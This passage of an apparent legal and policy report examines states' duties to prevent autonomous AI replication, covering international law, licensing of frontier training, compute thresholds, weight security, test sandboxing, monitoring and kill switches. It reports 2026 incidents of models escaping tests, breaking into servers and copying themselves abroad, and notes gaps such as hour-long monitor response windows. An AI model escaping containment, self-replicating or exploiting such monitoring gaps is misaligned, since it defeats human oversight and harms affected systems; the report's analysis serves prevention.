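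Druzin and colleagues try to avoid the cyber dispute by relying on precaution and the right to life. Their argument is strongest if the precautionary principle applies outside environmental law. They point to its use in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, in a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, and in the EU's courts. But they also cite authorities that weigh against their argument. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body observed that, at least outside environmental law, the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation". In 2006, a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule.

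Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires a government to act or merely permits it to. If it only permits action, it can help a government defend restrictions on AI products against a trade complaint, but it doesn't help another country hold a government responsible for failing to act.

The right to life is the stronger part of the argument. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect people from natural disasters and from dangerous activities, such as operating a waste site or a reservoir. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, which is close to what one would want for frontier AI. The danger can be years away. In a 2022 case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. A state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies,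 whereas Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the Corfu Channel rule or the no-harm principle only if the harm has occurred.

In its 1998 Osman judgment, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must act only against a "real and immediate risk" to life, and critics could cite that limit here. Druzin and colleagues reply that the limit comes from cases about police protection for particular people, and that states are held to a stricter standard in cases about dangerous activities. Their reply is convincing on this point, but a greater difficulty is that victims of a replicating system may live in another country.

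The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for environmental damage that its activities cause to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in April 2024, when it rejected a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other states. A victim in one European country might therefore have no human rights claim against another country that let the AI escape. Most copies would also not kill anyone, and the argument that Druzin and colleagues made about human extinction does not automatically apply to the theft of computing power.

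The duty is therefore firmer after a copy appears than before. If a government knows that a copy on its territory is doing serious damage to computers abroad, most of these authorities would require it to act, and even the Tallinn experts would agree. A duty to regulate developers in advance is more disputed, and has the best support where an escaped system could foreseeably kill people or cause physical damage.

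A cautious government still has good reason to act as if the wider duty existed. The right to life, the no-harm principle and the seabed opinion all lead to much the same measures, namely a legal framework for the dangerous activity and officials who supervise it. A government that adopts these measures will be in a better position whichever argument a court accepts.

### Four questions to ask of each measure

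The legal test covers a government's conduct as a whole, but it can be turned into questions about individual measures such as licences, customer checks and incident reports.

| Question | Legal reason for asking it | A measure that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it act on a step of replication? | Article 3 of the International Law Commission concerns measures that prevent or minimise the harm in question | A duty to label AI-generated images |
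| Is it binding? | The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea expects measures within the state's own legal system | A safety pledge that a company can withdraw |
| Is it enforced? | The International Court of Justice requires vigilance as well as rules | A reporting law whose reports no official reads |
| Is it proportionate? | The International Law Commission matches the degree of care to the degree of hazard | The same licence for a student's small model and a frontier model |

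The first question excludes many AI laws, such as those on privacy, discrimination or consumer protection. A government could enforce all of these strictly without making it any harder for a model to obtain its weights, rent a server or survive a shutdown. The five steps of replication give a concrete way to check whether a law would make replication harder.

A measure is binding if a public authority or a court can compel a company to comply. The seabed chamber considered that even a contract between the state and the company could not replace laws and regulations. The Pulp Mills test also requires the state to enforce its laws. Uruguay could show years of monitoring data, some of it from its own environmental agency. An AI regulator would need comparable evidence, such as inspection records, test results and records of how it responded when companies broke the rules.

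A measure can be disproportionate because it is too weak or too burdensome. A rule that costs little and affects few people needs less evidence to justify it than one that stops a company from training a model. How strict one measure needs to be can also depend on the others. A government that strictly controls model weights may be able to apply looser rules to who can rent computing power, but only until anyone can download the weights of a capable model.

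## Licensing of frontier AI training

A licence is permission from a public authority that a company needs to start or continue an activity. Licensing is the most intrusive measure a state could take against autonomous replication, and also the earliest, because a regulator can refuse permission before the model exists. No country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model, so any licensing scheme has to draw on proposals and on how older hazardous industries are licensed.

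Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), arguing that frontier models differ from ordinary software because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and the abilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, backed by enforcement, with licensing as the strictest option. They also warned that licences could slow innovation and protect established companies. Their safety standards mainly concerned the decision to release a model, and the escapes of 2026 happened before release.

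### From application to withdrawal

The licensing process would begin when a developer planned a training run that would use more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications), called a compute threshold. The developer can estimate the total in advance from the number of chips it will use and how long they will run.

The developer would then have to show what the model might be able to do. Since the model has not been trained yet, the evidence has to come from small trial runs and from the developer's previous model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, can help forecast how capable the model will be. To assess the risk of replication, the regulator would also want to know whether the previous model could access its own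 weights, obtain a server and install a working copy there.

Those results can go out of date quickly. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about five times as often as Opus 4.5, which came out three months earlier. A regulator who relied on the older model's results would have badly underestimated the newer model. A licence should therefore require new replication tests at fixed points during training, and the developer should not begin the next stage until the regulator has seen the results.

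The application would also need a security plan covering who can copy the weights, which outside systems the training environment can reach and how staff would disconnect it. At least one developer, Anthropic, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

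An independent regulator would be the natural body to decide on licences, but the law also has to specify what happens if it misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed regulator would therefore approve everything by default, whereas a licence would make developers wait for a decision, delaying even harmless models.

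The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, gives another reason to be careful with private testers. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities got top ratings.

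Approval would come with continuing conditions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the type of work and processor-hours for every computing job. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI research, but a regulator could use the same logs to detect a developer exceeding its licensed run or starting an undeclared one. They think a basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A licence could also require regular figures on how well people oversee a company's AI agents, one of the measures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish.

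Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so they can resume a suspended training run from the last one. Stopping a run that is already under way therefore mostly causes delay and leaves hardware idle. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). Lorica notes that it paused some training again after an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration in September and gained limited internet access.

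OpenAI made both decisions itself. A regulator would need the power to order the same steps on stated grounds, such as an escape, a failed security inspection or a sudden jump in replication skill. The order should also bind whoever runs the data centre, in case the developer does not comply.

If the developer failed to fix the problem, the regulator would withdraw the licence. Withdrawal has to cover the weights as well as the training, since a partly trained model may already be capable. The regulator could order the developer to delete the weights or to lock them away until it met the conditions.

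### Training, internal use and release

A licence required only for release would not have covered the escapes of 2026, which happened during training and testing. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

Nuclear regulators have long granted permission in stages. In the United States, a company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. A similar division for AI might look like this:

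| Permission | What it would allow | What the developer would show first |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The run itself, and the tests needed to judge the result | Forecasts of ability, a security plan and a way to stop the run |
| Internal use | Employees and AI agents working with the finished model inside the company | Replication and containment tests on the finished model |
| Release | Customers using the model, or anyone downloading its weights | Tests of the safeguards; for published weights, tests with the safeguards removed |

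The first permission should cover replication tests, because a developer cannot find out whether a model can replicate without letting it try. If the law treated these tests only as part of the application for a later licence, one of the riskiest stages would go unregulated.

Publishing a model's weights needs a stricter test than selling access to it, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the files. Other models can also copy published weights, as the Claude and GPT models did with Qwen's in the experiments by Air and colleagues.

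Some American proposals would reverse the last two stages, requiring three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model for its own research. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems. That doubt seems right for replication, because most customers cannot give a model anything like the access it would have inside the company that built it.

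### Does international law require a licence?

The best legal argument for licensing rests on Article 6 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention. A state must require prior authorisation for every hazardous activity that the articles cover, for any major change to one, and for any change that would make a harmless activity hazardous. The rule also applies to activities that began before the state adopted it. If an operator breaks the terms, the state must act, and must end the authorisation where necessary. Under Article 7, the state must base its authorisation decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.

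On this view, the "appropriate rules" that the International Court of Justice required in Pulp Mills would include a licence wherever the danger is great enough. A much larger training run, or giving an existing model new hacking tools, might count as a major change. The rule would also cover developers who started before it took effect.

States already accept licensing for comparable dangers. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to license nuclear installations, ban unlicensed operation, and have the power to suspend or revoke licences.

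But the Commission's articles are not binding and may not cover most of the harm that AI does. The nuclear convention can also support the view that the general duty of due diligence does not require licensing, because governments wrote compulsory licensing into that treaty and have written no such treaty for AI. Under the general duty, a state can usually choose its own means. Even the commentary on Article 6 leaves the form of authorisation to each state.

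The scheme fits software awkwardly. Under Article 8, a state must notify the countries likely to be affected by an activity and wait up to six months for their answers before authorising it. A state licensing a pulp mill on a border river would notify the country on the other side, but a state licensing a self-copying AI system could have to notify every country with a suitable data centre.

A state might therefore prefer registration, which is lighter than licensing. The EU's Seveso rules for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals rely mainly on notification and safety reports, although authorities must prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient. An AI law could similarly require a developer to file its plans and allow it to begin training after, say, 60 days unless the regulator objected.

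Requiring companies only to report training runs is much weaker than requiring a license. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the reporting rule gave officials no power to stop a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Liability is an even weaker substitute for licensing. It gives a company a reason to be careful, but courts award damages only after the harm, which might exceed everything the company owns. If the system has replicated, victims may be unable to show whose model it was.

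In its deep-sea mining opinion, the seabed chamber sensibly gave sponsoring states some discretion over their choice of means, but required them to weigh their options reasonably and in good faith. A government could probably meet that standard without a formal licence, as long as officials can examine a dangerous training run before it starts and stop it if necessary. A government that can only receive reports would be much like Britain in the Alabama dispute, with laws too weak to fulfil its duty.

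### Proposals in the United States

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, requires no federal licence for AI training. State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed, so the law makes companies disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. This reasoning is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against a power to halt a training run, because a legislature can grant that power without knowing which tests will matter in three years.

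Federal proposals go further. Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether this would help against replication depends on when officials could block a model. If they could block only its release, the law would not have prevented the 2026 escapes.

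Anthropic offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That standard would be hard to meet in a case of replication. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, nobody could have shown that a catastrophe was imminent.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would be based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he also suggested that the government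 should be able to block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

A power to block training is similar to a licensing requirement, except that a run can start without approval unless an official blocks it. The government therefore has to know about the run and find the danger in time. Combined with compulsory risk assessments before training, the blocking power would probably satisfy the duty to prevent. Without them, its effectiveness would depend heavily on what companies chose to reveal.

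The wait works as a limited licence for internal use. It would give testers two or three months to look for replication skills before the model got deep access to the systems that train its successor. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were taking a test, not building a new model. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version, but Lotz reports that it lasts only 14 days.

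David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

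The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help design rules that its smaller rivals would also have to follow. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem. It is a stronger objection to a badly drawn trigger for licensing than to licensing itself, because a rule that applies only to five or ten companies does not burden a firm that adapts a small model for its accounts department. The risk that the largest companies will write the tests is harder to remove, and is a reason to let outsiders write them.

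None of this is law yet. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this may change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Under international law, legislative deadlock does not excuse a state from its obligations.

### China's filing system

China comes closer to prior permission, but for a different purpose. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice the filing works much like an approval, because the provincial office of the internet regulator reviews the model and the company normally waits for clearance before launching. Applications built on an already cleared model go through a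 simpler registration.

The assessments focus on training data and the model's outputs, including political content. A model could pass by refusing forbidden questions and still be able to break into a server and copy itself there. The measures also exclude research and internal use that does not offer a service to the public in China. Such a system would not have covered OpenAI's agents in May or July.

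Still, the system shows that a government can review large numbers of models before launch without ending its AI industry, and much of the system could be reused for training licences. A model law first published in 2023 by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require permits for developing or providing any AI on a "negative list" of risky kinds. These permits would amount to training licences if the list included frontier models. The government has not adopted the model law, but the news site ifeng reported in November 2026 that China's economic planning agency intends to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could fill the gap before release if they cover models' capabilities as well as their outputs.

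### Which models a compute threshold would catch

The most commonly proposed training thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ but does not require a licence. California uses 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

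On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made both numbers look less safe by disclosing that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that an Anthropic colleague clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls the news bad for agreements that rely on tracking compute. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶ and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not.

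Training compute for the open-weight models has to be estimated roughly. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in use by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights. Its developer, Alibaba, reported using 36 trillion tokens for the earlier Qwen3 generation. If Alibaba used the same number for Qwen3.6-27B, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

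| Model | Likely training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (10 billion weights in use at a time) | About 2 × 10²⁴, assuming 36 trillion tokens | No | No |
| Qwen3.6-27B | About 6 × 10²⁴, on the same assumption | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below 10²⁶, by Nesov's guess | Probably | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos and Fable models | Above 10²⁶, by Nesov's guess | Yes | Probably |

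These figures are uncertain, but Alibaba would have had to train Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself through servers in four countries, on more than 60 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. Opus 4.6, which had the highest success rate in the same experiments, probably falls between the two thresholds. A licence that started at 10²⁶ might therefore have missed every model that made a working copy in those tests, except possibly GPT-5.4, whose training compute is not public.

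Sacks makes the opposite objection, that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is too low. In October he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because some frontier models were less than ten times above the threshold.

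Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. A common data-centre processor, the Nvidia H100, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million processor-hours, or some $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford this, and cheaper chips will let more of them do so. But most companies adapt existing models rather than train one from scratch at that scale.

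The law can use its definitions to protect companies that make small changes to somebody else's large model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Those companies fall outside the definition because they have not used that much computing power themselves.

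A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, halving the compute needed for the same result. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the same drop would take a little over two years. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which suggests that efficiency doubles faster than every 16 months.

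### Triggers based on ability or company size

California's legislature expected its threshold to need revision and required the state's technology department to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, according to the statute as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. These are good criteria for a licensing trigger too, but it must also identify the models that could replicate.

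| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, roughly | Yes, from records of chips and cloud use | Small, efficient models |
| Measured replication skill | No | Yes, with access to the model | Skills that testers fail to bring out |
| Company revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Capable new companies with little revenue |
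| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Only with the company's data | Abilities added by reinforcement learning |

Replication skill is the most relevant of these, but testers can measure it only once a model exists. The score also depends on how they treat refusals. GPT-5.4's success rate falls by more than half if refusals count as failures. A capability trigger should therefore ignore refusals, because otherwise a developer could get below a legal limit by training its model to refuse more often, without making it any less able to replicate.

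A licensing requirement could be based on company size, since a handful of companies build most frontier models. California already uses size as a second test, placing extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A size test can cover everything a company does, including the efficient models that a compute threshold misses. On its own it would be a poor trigger, because it would include large companies that don't develop AI and could miss start-ups that build dangerous models before they have any revenue.

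OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a server.

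A combination of triggers would work better than any single one. Developers could file a short registration for every run above 10²⁵ operations, which would take little effort and let the regulator know who is training large models. They would need a full licence for runs above 10²⁶ operations, or for runs of any size if their previous model had made working copies of itself or of another model in standard tests. The developer would know that test result before the next run began, and the rule would have required a licence for the successor to Opus 4.6 whatever its compute.

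This would still miss a new developer's first small model and a small model trained on a larger model's outputs. Lowering the threshold enough to cover these models would bring in many harmless projects, including university research. A state also cannot license training abroad. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of a small model that can replicate, anyone in the licensing state can download and run it, and the state would have to rely on measures that apply later, when the model tries to obtain computing power.

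## Containment and shutdown requirements

A developer that has permission to train a model can still lose control of it. Containment duties would govern how the developer stores, tests and uses the model, and shutdown duties would require that someone be able to stop it. Both interfere less with business than licensing does, because a developer can keep working while it complies.

### Securing the weights

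In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. A law could tie the required level to what a model can do.

The security levels describe people who want to steal a model, but they also apply to a model that might copy itself out. Such a model is much like a disloyal employee, because it already works on the company's machines. The third level therefore seems a sensible minimum for any model that has made working copies of itself in tests. A model that hacks as well as a government team would need a higher level.

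The law could also limit how many people and programs can access the weights, and require the company to log every access and block unapproved outgoing traffic. These demands are realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

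An inspector could compare the list of approved accounts with the access log and ask why each account needs access. The inspector could also have the company try to send a dummy file as large as the model's weights outside its network, to see whether the network blocks it and whether anyone notices. For Qwen3.6-27B, the file would be about 54 gigabytes in the common 16-bit format.

California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased model weights and managing the risks of internal use. Booth's claim that no laws govern the security of AI systems that companies use internally is therefore slightly too strong. But each company writes its own plan, so an inspector could check only whether the company had followed it.

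### Isolating tests

Anthropic admits that before the 2026 incidents its hacking tests relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, which a state could turn into legal duties with little rewriting.

By default, the test runs in a sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation. Before the first run, the model looks for a way out under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. Ideally, this trial takes place inside a second sandbox.

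Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that cannot finish a task tend to look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident were among the 198 its models had never solved. Instructions to the model should state limits as orders, such as not to access the internet, instead of claiming that it has no internet access.

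An inspector could ask for a dated record of the isolation check for each test and repeat some checks without warning. The inspector would need the right to enter testing contractors' premises as well as the developer's, because several of the 2026 break-ins began at a contractor.

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically cut critical systems off from the internet. Requiring the same isolation seems proportionate for hacking tests with the safeguards switched off, which are a small part of an AI company's work and probably the most dangerous. Requiring it for all AI development would be excessive, because most of that involves ordinary office work. Some hacking tests need internet access, and the law could allow those only if the tester can detect and halt a model that goes beyond its task.

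### Credentials and monitoring

An agent with a password can do whatever the password allows, so a law could require credentials that cover only the current task and expire when it ends. After July, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also designed its new network controls so that one compromised service would not by itself give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks.

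Monitoring is meant to catch what these limits fail to prevent. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

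OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Together, these limits allow an hour, which is long given that the model in the four-country experiment by Air and colleagues made a new copy about every 54 minutes, though on poorly defended servers.

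When Anthropic's new monitor for its own tests detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A law could require automatic blocking at the boundary of a test environment and leave slower human review for ambiguous cases. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Monitoring takes a considerable but not prohibitive amount of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to what the monitored models use, though this varies a lot between tasks.

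Monitoring does little good if staff ignore the alerts. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Inspectors should therefore read a sample of both dismissed and confirmed alerts. They could also arrange a harmless test event and time the response.

### The different powers to stop a model

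Stopping a replicating system may require several powers held by different organisations, although people often talk about a "kill switch" as if it were one device.

| Power | Developer | Cloud company | State | Once copies run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a process | On machines it controls | On machines it rents out | By ordering either company to act | The developer cannot reach them, but a foreign cloud company can |
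| Suspend an account | For its own users and agents | For its own customers | By order | Works only if the copy depends on that account |
| Close a data centre | If it owns the site | If it owns the site | By order, or by having the power cut | Needs the other state's help |
| Find copies held by others | Can describe the files, but has no right to search | Can search its own network, within privacy law | Through police and courts | Needs the other state's help |

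Ending a process is the quickest and most precise of these, and several companies sell tools for it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. The product can help an operator whose agents misbehave on systems the operator manages, but it can't stop a copy running on a stranger's server.

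A developer should also be able to say what it is running. OpenAI failed to do so after the Hugging Face break-in, when it overlooked one version of the models responsible. A law could require developers to keep an up-to-date list of every running model and every stored copy of its weights. An inspector could watch a shutdown drill and then check that nothing on the list was still running.

The person who can stop a model should not depend on the project's success. After its on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A regulator could require developers to name people for both roles on every shift, and could review past decisions to see whether those people ever used their authority.

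Closing a data centre is much cruder than isolating the affected machines, because it also stops the work of every other customer there, which might include a hospital. A state should use this power only when nobody can isolate those machines. It would also need to know beforehand which essential services depend on the site.

Finding copies held by others is the hardest task, but police have done something similar with ordinary malware. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had worked with French authorities to delete the malware PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers. The operation relied on a deletion command built into PlugX, and the American warrants covered only computers in the United States. A copied AI model would probably have no such command, and a state that searched computers abroad without permission could violate another country's sovereignty.

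In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more ambitious switch. According to Axios, AI chips would run only with a valid "operating license", so withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. This is the only one of these powers that might stop a copy abroad without local help. But it would not affect chips already in use, and few governments would want another country to be able to switch off their data centres.

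### A shutdown by export control

The United States has already made a company switch off frontier models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens only, so it disabled the models worldwide, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

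The episode shows that a government can cut off users quickly when the developer cooperates. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop a replicating system, because the order concerned who could use the models. Cutting off customers does not stop a model from running inside the company, where the 2026 escapes began.

The legal basis was also shaky. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export control law unprecedented. Anthropic chose not to challenge it in court, but another company might, perhaps during an emergency.

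CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order also hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has only blunt tools and no standard way to choose a proportionate remedy. Under the duty to prevent, a state would be safer with a law that sets out in advance when officials may stop a model, how much of it they may stop and how a company can appeal.

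### Shutdown duties in law

California came close to adopting such a law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, it would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down resources for customers using enough computing power to train a covered model.

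SB 1047 gave duties to both the developer and the cloud company. Its shutdown requirement covered only models "under the developer's control", which was fair to companies that publish their weights, since they cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. But this limit also excluded escaped copies, so the requirement would have helped before replication and hardly at all afterwards.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*), mainly because it selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, later succeeded in copying itself, which supports his objection. That is a reason to change how the law selects models, but not a reason to drop the requirement that developers be able to shut them down. California's 2025 law on frontier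 AI left out the shutdown duty.

The closest duties now in force are probably in the EU. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are binding, but withdrawing a model from the market does not necessarily stop it from running inside a laboratory. The Act's requirement for a stop button or similar procedure applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment software.

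The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to take four separate steps: stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, which investigators might need to recognise copies elsewhere. The department would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means.

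A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. At the end of November, the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill's main weakness is its definitions. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only and was being tested at the time. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the model is inside another company's servers, but a law about escapes should not depend on a court accepting that argument. Congress could fix this by covering unreleased models and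 any test that affects an outside system.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill specifies fairly well who would trigger a shutdown. It is less clear about when a shutdown would be justified, because one of its triggers is a system pursuing any goal its developer did not intend, which could describe many ordinary errors.

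An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that a compulsory switch would itself be a security hole. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the American government. The comparison is inexact because the bill would have companies control their own switches. Still, an attacker who took over a switch could shut down services that millions of people use. A regulator should therefore require companies to have at least two people approve a full shutdown and to keep the controls off systems that AI agents can reach.

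Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the problem that a model might copy itself elsewhere before anyone uses the switch. This is the most important problem for replication, and no shutdown duty on the developer can solve it.

### Planning for an emergency

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention requires a state to develop contingency plans for emergencies, working where appropriate with international organisations and the states likely to be affected. Article 17 requires it to notify those states of an emergency without delay. A plan costs little compared with a licensing system, so whatever the articles' legal force, a government that had no plan after July 2026 would find that hard to excuse.

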